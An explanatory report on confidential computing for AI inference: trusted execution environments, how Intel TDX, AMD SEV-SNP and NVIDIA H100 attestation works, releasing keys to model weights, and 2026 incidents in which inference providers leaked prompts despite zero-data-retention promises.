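# Can hardware and cloud providers describe their security guarantees for AI workloads without exposing their systems?

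## What do AI developers need to know about machines they cannot inspect?

Confidential computing is a family of techniques for protecting data while a computer is processing it. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before it can calculate with it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it. This matters particularly to AI developers because many of them run their models in data centres that belong to someone else. The provider, usually a cloud company, runs the machines and rents them out. A chip vendor such as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA designs the processors and certifies the cryptographic keys inside them. A developer normally cannot enter the data centre and inspect the software on its servers, so it has to decide whether to hand over a model based on what the provider is willing to disclose.

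### Who hides what from whom

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a whitepaper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes three parties to inference, the stage when a trained model turns an input into an output. The model owner, usually the AI developer that trained the model, holds its architecture and its weights, the learned numbers that encode its abilities. The data owner sends prompts and receives answers. The service provider supplies either bare machines, on which the model owner builds its own service, or a finished service such as Amazon Bedrock. With a finished service, more of the software between the customer and the model belongs to the provider.

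The model owner wants to keep its weights and architecture secret from the data owner and the provider without having to trust either. The data owner wants the same protection for prompts and answers. The provider wants to host the workload while assuring both that it cannot see their model or data.

Inference multiplies the inputs by the weights, and both must be unencrypted in the same place when that happens. Homomorphic encryption, a method of calculating on data without decrypting it, would remove this requirement, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not mature enough for the scale and speed that AI inference requires. The engineering task is therefore to build an environment where the inputs and weights can be decrypted and used together, but which the cloud provider cannot access.

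That place is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose memory the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. Even the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can normally access all of the machine's memory, cannot reach into it, and debugging tools such as breakpoints do not work inside. A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that holds an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both provide one. Protecting a whole virtual machine is simpler to work with than a smaller TEE, but it puts the operating system and its services inside the protected area, which gives an attacker more to target.

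Isolation only helps remote customers if they can check that it is switched on, which they do through measurement and attestation. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of software or settings, taken as the machine loads them. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software. An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that reports measurements to a remote party. The signature is only as trustworthy as the root of trust, the component and key on which every later check depends. Anyone who obtained that key could sign a false statement about any software. The trusted computing base is the wider set of all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold, and no design eliminates it entirely.

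According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a developer must be able to confirm that the program about to receive its weights is the one it authorised. It must also be able to audit where the weights go inside that program, so that nothing copies or logs them outside the protected area. Attestation can confirm which program is running if the root of trust is sound, but it doesn't show where that program sends the weights. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) describes a similar problem with prompts. An approved application could return the correct answer and still log the prompt to the untrusted host machine, even though its attestation was accurate.

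### What the provider has to guarantee

The first guarantee Pattern Labs and Anthropic list for providers is isolation. They want hardware to enforce it, because one kernel module can disable or bypass a guard that is only another kernel module. The provider must also supply attestation of the running workload and vouch for the root of trust, guaranteeing that the private key has not leaked and that the hardware measures and signs correctly. It can optionally restrict what its own operators can access.

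Keeping staff out of the customer's virtual machines is only part of that last job. Every cloud also has a control plane, the administrative interfaces through which someone can shut down a machine, duplicate it or change its security policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the damage an intruder could do there without touching a TEE. An intruder who steals one of the developer's administrator accounts can find the encrypted weights in cloud storage, find the key that protects them, and edit one policy to gain permission to decrypt them.

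Some of these guarantees come with evidence a customer can check, while others must be taken on trust. A customer can check an attestation remotely, but nobody can confirm remotely that a signing key has never leaked. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that outsiders have difficulty verifying limits on operators' access. Amazon writes such limits into the service terms for its Nitro System, and a third party has reviewed them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell systems that offer some of the guarantees, but even the full set would cover only inference, so a careless backup of the weights on another server would leave them exposed.

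### Why providers do not let customers in

Providers have four reasons not to let customers inspect the machines, even though inspection would seem to be the remedy. Only one of those reasons is well documented.

Openness about security can help attackers. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, acknowledges in its report on securing model weights that security teams hold information they cannot responsibly share outside their organisations. The measures it lists for strongly defended AI companies include designating which details of the weight security system are sensitive. Inspectors also add risk. RAND counts third-party auditors, along with employees, among the people whose access to internal networks an attacker could use for the next step of an attack. RAND was writing about AI companies, but its argument largely applies to cloud providers too.

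Keeping a design secret slows down a criminal who has to study the particular system, but it does much less against a state that already knows of many flaws in everyday software. RAND's catalogue of attacks includes vulnerabilities in software so common that an attacker can expect to find it on the target however the target is set up, and the best-funded groups, including states, put substantial resources into finding them. RAND also points out that when a company plans its security entirely in secret, one team's idiosyncratic view of the risk can have consequences far outside the company.

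A provider that restricts its own staff's access to protect customers' data can hardly give an outside inspector more. But to confirm that operators cannot reach customers' workloads, an inspector would need nearly the same access as an operator, on machines that many customers share. This objection is weaker where TEEs work as intended, because the inspector could not read protected memory either, though they could still see logs, network routes and customers' names.

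Providers may withhold details to protect trade secrets and avoid the cost of inspections, but these reasons are inferred from how the business works, not documented. A provider's customers can include its competitors, and the design of a custom chip or the software that assigns jobs to machines may be valuable to them. The provider therefore has reason to limit who sees the design, but a reviewer who doesn't compete with it could still examine the design under a confidentiality agreement. Inspections are also hard to scale, because a provider with thousands of customers could not host a team from each of them and repeat the process after every significant software update. This seems to favor inspecting once and sharing the result, or providing evidence that a customer's own computer can check, over disclosing nothing.

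### What RAND asks for model weights

AI developers mainly need to protect their models' weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated in 2024 that a thief who had the weights would pay less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The thief could also run the model without the developer's restrictions and monitoring, which is why RAND treats the theft of a frontier model as a possible national security matter as well as a loss of property.

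RAND grades defences on five security levels according to the attackers they could stop. A system at security level 4 (SL4) would probably defeat most routine operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, the kind that the top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred times a year. Someone could plausibly say the same of an SL5 system against the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most.

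RAND recommends confidential computing from SL4, "when available", and SL5 includes every SL4 measure. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise RAND's conditions for its use: the TEE must include protection against physical attack, and the key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and stay there. The code inside must be fixed in advance, signed and audited, and the audit must establish that the code does not leak the weights and uses them only as the AI workload requires. A developer therefore cannot reach SL4 through attestations alone, because somebody must also have examined the code. The developer must also consider the provider's security, because from SL3 upwards RAND recommends that security in the supply chain match the organisation's own.

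RAND reported in mid-2024 that the experts it had interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step for protecting weights. But RAND judged the technology nascent and not ready for production, and SL5 out of reach for the time being. The experts agreed on very little about the top security levels in general. Some thought SL3 measures would suffice against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

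### Zero data retention in November 2026

Customers who send prompts to hosted models have mostly had to rely on "zero data retention" (ZDR), which is a weaker protection than a TEE. Under ZDR, the provider promises not to store a customer's prompts and answers. Kang observes that such arrangements state a policy but give users no evidence that the software enforces it.

In November 2026, a test by Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, revealed three provider breaches, stolen prompts and ignored zero data retention (ZDR) settings (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). Dragos had seeded two million AI prompts with canary tokens, which are planted secrets with no legitimate use. The tokens were unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Any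 use of a token meant that someone had read the prompt containing it.

The earliest of the three breaches dated from mid-July, and none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the attacker took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, so the attacker must have been copying traffic where it first arrived. Some of the requests stolen in the three breaches carried the ZDR flag, but Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

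Prompts have also leaked without an intruder. Sellers on an AI marketplace offered models at the lowest prices and logged the requests they received. The Hacker News reports that a Chinese AI lab opened the planted links in over half of the test prompts that reached its models, and in about two thirds of those marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection". It also opened links from prompts sent to American companies that host its models, so choosing an American host had not kept the prompts from the lab. Dragos did not name the lab at first, but a week later The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Dragos had identified MiniMax as the company whose infrastructure exposed the data of users who had opted out of retention. According to Kang, MiniMax has since acknowledged that its security system saved links from prompts, including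 some ZDR requests, and opened them later. The purpose may have been innocent, but saving links from ZDR requests is still retention.

OpenRouter, a gateway that routes customers' requests to many outside providers, acted on the findings within days. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company dropped three providers and withdrew ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. An endpoint can lose ZDR eligibility and stay on the platform. OpenRouter withdrew eligibility from some endpoints only as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of proven violations. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company plans to run similar tests continuously and wants "appropriate assurances and validation" before it restores any endpoint, but it does not specify what would count as either.

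A great advantage of Dragos's method is that it required no access or documents from the providers. It can prove a promise false if someone uses a canary, but an untouched canary proves little, since a careful thief could keep the prompt and leave the bait alone.

A separate break-in, at the inference provider Fireworks AI, was closer to what model owners worry about. According to Cornelißen's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026), attackers struck on 23 October at a cloud company that ran Fireworks' development machines, and a day later they reached some customers' credentials, datasets and incomplete model weights. One of the customers was Notion, which makes workspace software. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says that Fireworks reported the theft of a small set of data on 2 November, and that Notion found only synthetic test material in it. By 8 November, the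 data confirmed stolen included transcripts of customers' AI chats. The breach affected fewer than one per cent of Notion's workspaces. Cornelißen adds that Fireworks had promised by contract to retain no data, and that Notion discovered only during its investigation that Fireworks had retained some.

### Four ways to describe security

A provider can describe its security by making a promise, which reveals no secrets but gives the customer little means of telling whether the provider keeps it. In an outside review, an examiner inspects the system in confidence and publishes a verdict for people who aren't allowed to inspect it themselves. A proof shows mathematically that, under stated assumptions, software cannot do a certain thing, such as write a prompt to a file. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware of what the machine is running. These methods can be combined. In Kang's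 design, a proof establishes how the approved software handles private data, attestation establishes that the machine is running that software, and the customer's computer checks the evidence before it sends anything.

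## How does a processor prove what it is running?

A customer must be able to trust an attestation even though it comes from a machine owned by a provider they may not trust. The provider controls the network, the host operating system and the hypervisor (the software that creates and runs virtual machines), so it could fake any message they produce. The customer therefore needs a statement signed with a key that the provider cannot reach. That key depends on a secret that the chip vendor puts into the processor at the factory.

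### Who checks the evidence

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's protocols, has published a common vocabulary for attestation called the Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) architecture. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) defines the attester as the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. An endorser, usually the chip vendor, vouches that the attester measures and signs correctly. A reference value provider supplies the measurements that approved software should produce.

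One organisation can hold several of these roles. When an AI developer rents a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor, the virtual machine is the attester and Intel is the endorser. The developer is the relying party, and it may also supply the reference values if it built the software.

The evidence can take two routes. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that uses the background-check model. Its key server forwards each attestation to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, and gets back a signed token.

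Intel then both vouches for the chip and checks the evidence. A developer that wants to rely less on Intel can check the evidence itself, because Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide allows any party to verify an attestation and choose which checks to make. The developer would still depend on Intel's certificates.

### From the factory secret to the signature

Intel calls a confidential virtual machine a trust domain and the signed attestation a quote. Before a server can produce quotes, its provider has to register it with Intel. The server's startup firmware assembles a manifest of the server's processors that includes their shared keys in encrypted form. Intel's registration service uses the manifest to confirm that the processors are genuine, then issues a certificate for the server's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). The server derives this key from secrets in the hardware and the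 versions of its security components.

An attestation key, separate from the PCK, signs each quote. Intel supplies two small programs that run inside SGX, its older kind of TEE, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that one of them, the Quoting Enclave, generates the attestation key, and the other uses the PCK to certify it. The verifier checks that the attestation key signed the quote, that the PCK signed the attestation key, and that Intel signed the certificate for the PCK. If all the signatures are valid and Intel has revoked none of the certificates, the quote came from a genuine Intel processor, unless someone has stolen a key.

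### How each layer measures the next

A genuine signature is only useful if the measurements it covers are accurate. A virtual machine starts in stages, with its firmware loading the kernel and the kernel loading the applications. Each stage measures the next by hashing it before running it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, read-only startup code measures the bootloader, the program that loads the kernel, and the bootloader then measures the kernel. The bootloader must not be able to alter its own recorded measurement, or a malicious bootloader could replace it with the measurement of a clean one.

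TDX keeps these records in registers that software can add to but cannot overwrite. Engineers call this "extending" a register, and the formula is:

new = H(old || H(component))

H is the hash function SHA-384, which always produces 48 bytes, and || joins two byte strings end to end. The processor hashes the component, attaches that hash to the register's old value, and hashes the combination to get the new value. According to *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026), nobody can remove or modify a measurement once it has been added this way.

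Suppose a register starts at zero and the machine loads component A, then component B. The final value is H(H(0 || H(A)) || H(B)). If the machine loads B first, the final value is H(H(0 || H(B)) || H(A)), which is a different number. The order matters for security even when the components are the same. If A is a program that checks the disk for tampering and B is a program stored on that disk, loading A first means the check happens before B can run. If B loads first, it could disable the check.

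The formula also stops a malicious component from hiding that it was loaded. An earlier stage adds the component's hash to the register before the component runs. The component can extend the register further, but to reach the approved value it would have to find an input that SHA-384 hashes to one particular output, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

### What a TDX quote contains

The body of a quote is only 584 bytes long in the format that Intel documents for TDX. These are the fields that matter most to an AI developer:

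| Field | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | 48 bytes | Hash of the virtual machine's initial contents, mainly its firmware; fixed for as long as the machine runs |
| RTMR0 | 48 bytes | Firmware data and settings |
| RTMR1 | 48 bytes | Kernel, the small file system that it loads first, and startup parameters |
| RTMR2 | 48 bytes | Applications and other software outside the kernel |
| RTMR3 | 48 bytes | Reserved in the standard layout; customers can put their own measurements here |
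| MRSEAM | 48 bytes | Hash of the TDX Module |
| TEE_TCB_SVN | 16 bytes | Security version numbers |
| TDATTRIBUTES | 8 bytes | Settings, including whether debug mode is on |
| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes | Anything that the virtual machine chooses to include |

The four RTMRs are runtime measurement registers, which software extends using the formula above. The TDX Module is Intel firmware that sits between the hypervisor and the virtual machine and isolates them from each other.

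To get a quote, the virtual machine gives its 64 bytes of report data to the TDX Module and asks for a report. *PAL*M* (2026) describes how the processor protects the report as it passes through the untrusted host, by attaching a message authentication code, a checksum that nobody can compute without a secret key. The Quoting Enclave, which runs on the same server, checks the code and signs the report, turning it into a quote. The host could refuse to pass the report on, but it could not change a measurement without the Quoting Enclave detecting it.

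A dishonest provider could still save a quote from a clean machine, corrupt the machine and then send the old quote. To prevent this, the verifier first sends a nonce, a random number used only once, as *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains. The virtual machine puts the nonce into its report data. An old quote would contain the wrong nonce, and the provider couldn't replace it without invalidating the signature, which covers that field.

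The virtual machine can use the same 64 bytes to authenticate a public key, so that the customer can encrypt a message that only this machine can decrypt. (Whether the customer's connection ends at the attested machine is a separate problem.) If the nonce and the key do not both fit, the machine can hash them together and include the hash instead. The verifier already has the nonce and receives the key alongside the quote, so it can compute the same hash and check that it matches the one in the quote.

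The debug setting is easy to overlook. In debug mode, the host can read the virtual machine's memory, so a quote with correct measurements and a valid signature gives no protection. In its documentation, Intel classes any virtual machine in debug mode as untrusted.

The security version numbers cover the layers underneath the customer's software. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) lists the TDX Module, the loaders that install it and the processor hardware among the components with their own numbers. Intel publishes tables showing which versions contain its latest security fixes, and the verifier compares the quote with these tables. The tables expire 30 days after they are downloaded, so the verifier has to keep fetching new ones.

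### How AMD's SEV-SNP differs

AMD's SEV-SNP does the same job with fewer parts. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, measures the virtual machine and signs the report itself. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how this processor derives its signing key from secrets fused into the chip and from the firmware versions. The derivation works in only one direction, so someone with the key for an old firmware version could not use it to calculate the key for a newer one. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs the certificate for the chip's key. The verifier should keep its own copy of the root key, because an attacker on the network could replace a downloaded copy with a fake.

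That protection has failed on one generation of chips. Asad and colleagues report that researchers chained several firmware flaws to extract the secret seed from first-generation SEV-SNP processors. With the seed, they could forge reports for any firmware version. A patch later closed the attack's entry point.

SEV-SNP builds its main measurement, the launch digest, one page of memory at a time. For each page, the secure processor hashes together the previous digest, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and access permissions. As with TDX, the order in which pages are added affects the digest. The attestation report also contains 64 bytes that the virtual machine supplies and several sets of firmware versions, one of which lists the oldest versions the platform will roll back to.

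The biggest difference is that SEV-SNP has no equivalent of the runtime registers, as Rezabek and colleagues point out. In a typical setup, the launch digest covers the firmware, the kernel, its startup parameters and the first small file system, but not programs that the machine later loads from a disk or downloads. A developer using AMD hardware therefore has to put everything they want measured into the launch image, or include a measured component that checks whatever loads afterwards. One option is a virtual TPM, a software version of the chip that stores startup measurements in ordinary computers. The virtual TPM runs at a higher privilege level than the operating system.

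SEV-SNP also lets a customer sign the expected digest in advance, and the secure processor stops the launch if the digest doesn't match. Without this feature, the verifier would discover a modified image only from the report, after the image had run.

### Releasing the key to a model's weights

An AI developer can use attestation to decide which machines may decrypt its model. Birkholz and colleagues list a similar use case, in which a manufacturer sends a machine learning model, or the key to one, only to devices that pass attestation.

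The virtual machine's software image cannot contain the key that decrypts the model's weights, because anyone who has the image could extract the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore propose a generic program that loads whatever model it receives and gets the key from a separate key server. The virtual machine opens a secure connection to the key server and sends an attestation containing a temporary public key. If the attestation passes, the server encrypts the decryption key with that public key and sends it back. The matching private key never leaves the virtual machine, so the host relaying the messages cannot read the reply.

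Suppose a developer has built such a program and recorded its measurements as reference values. Two rented machines, A and B, request the key. The key server sends each a fresh nonce, and each replies with a quote. The values below are invented and cut to four characters; a real measurement is 96 characters long.

| Check | Key server requires | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid chain to Intel, nothing revoked | Valid | Valid |
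| Report data | Hash of the new nonce and the machine's public key | 58c0, correct | e713, correct |
| MRTD | a31f | a31f | a31f |
| RTMR0 | 07b9 | 07b9 | 07b9 |
| RTMR1 | 6be2 | 6be2 | 6be2 |
| RTMR2 | d904 | d904 | d904 |
| Debug mode | Off | Off | Off |
| TDX Module version | 7 or higher | 7 | 5 |
| Result | | Key released | Key refused |

Machine B runs the same customer software as machine A, also on a genuine processor, but its TDX Module is two versions behind. Suppose version 6 fixed a flaw that let the host read a virtual machine's memory. If the key server gave machine B the key, the provider or an intruder on the host could use that flaw to copy the weights.

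The developer has to write this rule into the key server, because Intel's software does not impose it. In the documentation for Intel's verification library, an invalid signature or a revoked certificate is a "terminal" result, meaning that no policy should accept the quote. "Out of date" is non-terminal, and the relying party decides what to do about it. The library can report that a check ran successfully even when the quote is out of date or the version tables used to judge it have expired. Under Intel's strict policy, the key server must confirm that the check ran, none of the tables had expired, and the result was "OK". A key server that confirmed only that the check ran would release the key to machine B.

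However, a key server that enforced each new minimum version immediately would reject every machine that the provider had not yet updated. Intel aims to publish security updates that raise the required versions twice a year, and only the provider can install them. Some of these updates require the provider to reboot the server and register it with Intel again. A developer that needs its service to stay up will probably allow some time for the updates and accept a publicly known flaw in the meantime.

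A provider can sometimes update the TDX Module while a virtual machine that already has the key keeps running. Intel's library has a separate result for this case, because the platform is now current but the virtual machine's secrets were exposed to the old flaw. The relying party must then decide whether to replace those secrets. A developer can easily issue a new key, but that does not help if someone has already copied the weights.

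Checking the virtual machine may not be enough if other people can get inside it. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software across many servers, gives administrators a command that opens a session inside a running machine. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, point out that an administrator could use this command to read data inside a confidential virtual machine without breaking any hardware protection. Their system first attests the virtual machine and its graphics processor (GPU), which produces its own evidence. A measured part of the kernel then hashes the AI application, and the key server releases the decryption keys only if that hash also matches the customer's policy. They also disabled the kernel features that copy memory to a file, so that an administrator could not use them to take the released keys from the application. In tests with a small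 language model, this extra layer caused no measurable slowdown compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine.

### Where to keep the key server

The key server becomes a target as soon as the weights depend on it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep it.

The provider's own key management service is the most convenient option, partly because some can already check attestations. But an intruder who took over the provider, or the developer's account with it, could edit the key's policy, as described earlier, and wouldn't need to forge a quote.

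The developer can instead run a key server on a machine it controls, perhaps at a different cloud company or in its own building. An intruder in the provider's systems then cannot change the policy. However, the developer has to secure a connection across an outside network, protect the keys itself and write software that checks attestations correctly. Checking them correctly is harder than it sounds, as the "out of date" result shows, and a mistake could release the key to the wrong machine.

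The most protective choice is to run the key server inside the TEE with the model. RAND requires the key to stay inside the TEE for SL4 and SL5, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this design is effectively the only way to meet that condition. But some virtual-machine TEEs have no secure permanent storage and no way to regenerate the same secret after a restart. The developer may then have to keep the machine running indefinitely and store the key in its encrypted memory, where a power cut could destroy it. The key also depends on the same hardware protection as the weights. Schambach and colleagues chose a related design, in which the key server runs in a separate TEE that users can attest before they entrust it with anything.

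Whichever place the developer chooses, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the key server offline until a machine needs to load the weights, so that an intruder has less time to attack it. This seems sensible for a service that rarely loads its model, but it would be awkward for one that starts new machines throughout the day.

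### A measurement identifies code but does not judge it

Machine A could pass every check in the example and still leak the weights, because its measurements would match the reference values even if those values came from a faulty program. According to Asad and colleagues, a measurement identifies software but does not describe how it behaves. An image with a hidden backdoor produces as valid a measurement as a clean image does, so the verifier can reject it only by comparing its measurement with those of software known to be trustworthy.

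A measurement taken at startup also doesn't show what happens to the program afterwards. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the running program may take control of it without loading anything that the machine would measure. New quotes from that machine would still contain the approved values. The attacker could have the machine request a quote containing the attacker's own public key, and a key server that checked everything correctly would still encrypt the key to the model weights for the attacker.

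The reference values are therefore only as trustworthy as the audit behind them. An auditor must also confirm that the source code produces the program with the approved hash. Reproducible builds make this possible, but only for people who are allowed to see the source.

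## What can an AI accelerator prove about itself?

An Intel or AMD attestation covers the processor and the software in a confidential virtual machine, but a large model runs mostly on an accelerator, usually a GPU. The weights and prompts sit in the GPU's own memory in plaintext while the model runs, and on an ordinary GPU the host's administrators can read that memory. A developer who checked every field of a TDX quote and then loaded a model onto such a GPU would still expose the weights to the provider.

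Disks and network cards don't create this problem, because they can store or carry encrypted data without the key. The data also has to travel to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) note in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that earlier researchers reconstructed neural networks by recording such traffic.

### How NVIDIA protects a GPU

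NVIDIA's H100, from its Hopper generation, was the first GPU to support confidential computing. The feature shipped in 2023, and NVIDIA's later Blackwell GPUs also have it. The feature requires a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The GPU sets aside most of its memory as a protected region that the host cannot read.

Inside that region the data is still in plaintext. The blogger elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, notes that the H100 controls access to its memory but does not encrypt it. In 2024 RAND judged that GPUs did not meet its SL4 condition of protection against physical attack. NVIDIA's own threat model excludes an attacker who opens the chip's package to probe the memory inside. (Forged GPU attestations, which involve tampering with the hardware, are a separate problem.)

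Protection begins with secure boot. Permanent code in the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, and on some boards a separate security chip checks it too. That firmware checks the next piece, which NVIDIA's driver supplies from inside the confidential virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025) that the hardware then blocks any change to the firmware until the GPU resets.

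Next, the driver and a small controller on the GPU agree on a shared secret using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. From this secret they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues counted 44 keys on an H100. Six protect traffic with the controller, six protect traffic with a security processor called SEC2, and 32 belong to eight copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU.

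The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through what NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that the host can read. To load a model, software in the virtual machine encrypts a block of weights and puts it in the buffer. A copy engine fetches the block, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region. Results travel back the same way. Both sides also keep a counter that changes with every message, so the GPU rejects an old block if the host resends it.

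A newer standard, TDISP, would let the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted connection, but both the processor and the GPU must support it. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's release notes for its 590 driver show that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still relied on staging buffers.

The last protection is a firewall on the PCIe connection. It blocks the host from accessing the protected memory and most of the GPU's registers, the small storage locations that software uses to read the chip's status and change its settings.

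### What the GPU's report contains

Each GPU leaves the factory with a unique identity key fused into it. When it starts, it combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs its attestation reports. The verifier, usually a program inside the confidential virtual machine, then checks the report in several steps:

1. It follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because a corrupted driver could supply a fake.
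2. It asks NVIDIA's online revocation service whether the certificates are still valid.
3. It checks the signature on the report, which contains 64 measurement records. Each record holds the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings.
4. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads NVIDIA's signed reference files for those versions.
5. It compares the measurements with the values that the reference files allow.

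If any measurement doesn't match, the GPU is not in the expected state. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU to "ready", and it will start accepting work.

In the earlier key server example, the developer could calculate its own reference values. Here, NVIDIA writes the firmware, signs the list of acceptable hashes and runs the revocation service, so the developer has to trust NVIDIA about what the firmware does. NVIDIA also offers its own verification service to do the checking.

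### Testing a design that NVIDIA keeps closed

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, tried to find out how much of this an outsider could confirm. They describe three obstacles. NVIDIA publishes overviews but no full specification, and some security components appear only as boxes in its diagrams. Most of the relevant code is closed, either built into the GPU or distributed only as compiled programs. The system is also complex, because NVIDIA added the new protections to older software that moves data in several different ways.

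Without a specification, Gu and colleagues could not settle even basic questions, such as which of the GPU's security processors produces attestations. NVIDIA named one in a talk and another in its patents. Gu and colleagues concluded that the difference did not affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. In *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, Egan (2025) complains more broadly that hardware vendors and cloud providers are developing these protocols with limited input from other security experts.

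To get around the obstacles, Gu and colleagues added monitoring code to the parts of the driver that NVIDIA has made public. They also replaced some of the libraries that the closed parts use with modified versions, and compared what they saw with the patents. Their test server had eight H100s, but its software allowed only one at a time in a confidential virtual machine.

One experiment tested the firewall. The researchers played the part of a hostile host and read the GPU's entire 16 MB register space in steps of four bytes, about 4.2 million reads in all. They did this with protection off and then with it on:

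| Result of the read | Protection off | Protection on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |
| Zero | The remainder | 99.78% |

The firewall hides almost everything. It returns a zero rather than an error, so the host can't tell whether a register is hidden or there is nothing at that address. However, nobody outside NVIDIA knows what all of the 1,042 visible fields mean. Some registers have to stay visible so that the host can manage the GPU. These might contain nothing more sensitive than a temperature reading, or they might reveal something about the workload. Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA to explain what the fields do and why they must be visible. A description of each field would show whether any of them reveal something about the workload, and it would expose much less of the design than publishing the firmware.

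The researchers also traced the six paths that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU:

| Path | What it carries | What a hostile host could still see or do |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the GPU's controller | Management commands | Read the unencrypted details around each call, and possibly reorder, repeat or drop calls |
| Memory transfers through the controller | Blocks of data | Tell large transfers from small ones by their timing |
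| Memory faults | Error reports | See that a fault has occurred, but not its contents |
| Unified virtual memory | Commands for managing memory shared by the processor and GPU | Read and alter the queue of one setup channel, though the GPU checks the signatures on its commands |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase memory that is no longer needed | Read the commands and interfere with the signal that the erasing is finished |
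| CUDA | Weights, prompts and the programs that process them | Unknown |

The first five paths leak information about activity, not the data itself. For example, commands sent to the GPU's controller are encrypted, but each has a plaintext header. The researchers identified 1,588 command types in NVIDIA's software kit and found that a header can sometimes reveal the type of call. In another test, they timed all 4,394 memory transfers through the controller during one virtual machine's lifetime. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or fewer.

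An observer could use such clues to infer what kind of computation is running, and an attacker who interfered with the calls or signals could partly undermine the computation's integrity. But Gu and colleagues did not report recovering any weights or prompts. They disclosed their findings to NVIDIA and recommended that it also encrypt the headers and queues and make transfer times harder to distinguish.

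The researchers couldn't judge the sixth path, which matters most to an AI developer. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, and its main components are closed-source. The researchers saw it collect session keys and call an encryption library, but they could not follow what it did with the data. They call their account of how CUDA protects weights "reasoned speculation".

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, copied 8.25 GiB of data from a GPU to the processor and counted 17,505 calls to the decryption function. Those calls handled 8.44 GiB, which is good evidence that most of the data crossed the connection encrypted. The test provides little evidence about smaller items, such as the settings used to launch a program, because they could go unprotected without noticeably changing the total.

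### Confidential H100s on Google Cloud

A customer on a commercial cloud has less access to the machine than Gu and colleagues had to theirs. The security company CENSUS tried out Google Cloud's early-access servers, which combined Intel TDX with H100 GPUs, and published its results in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). The attestations generally worked as intended, but the processor and the GPU produced separate evidence, and Intel's service for checking both together did not work on Google Cloud at the time.

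CENSUS itself therefore had to link the TDX quote to the GPU report. A server inside the confidential virtual machine created a certificate and put its hash in the TDX quote. The customer's computer checked the quote, then accepted the GPU's result only over a connection secured by that certificate. Without this link, a dishonest provider could have presented a valid quote from one machine with a valid GPU report from another. By 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company's verification service could check evidence from both chips together.

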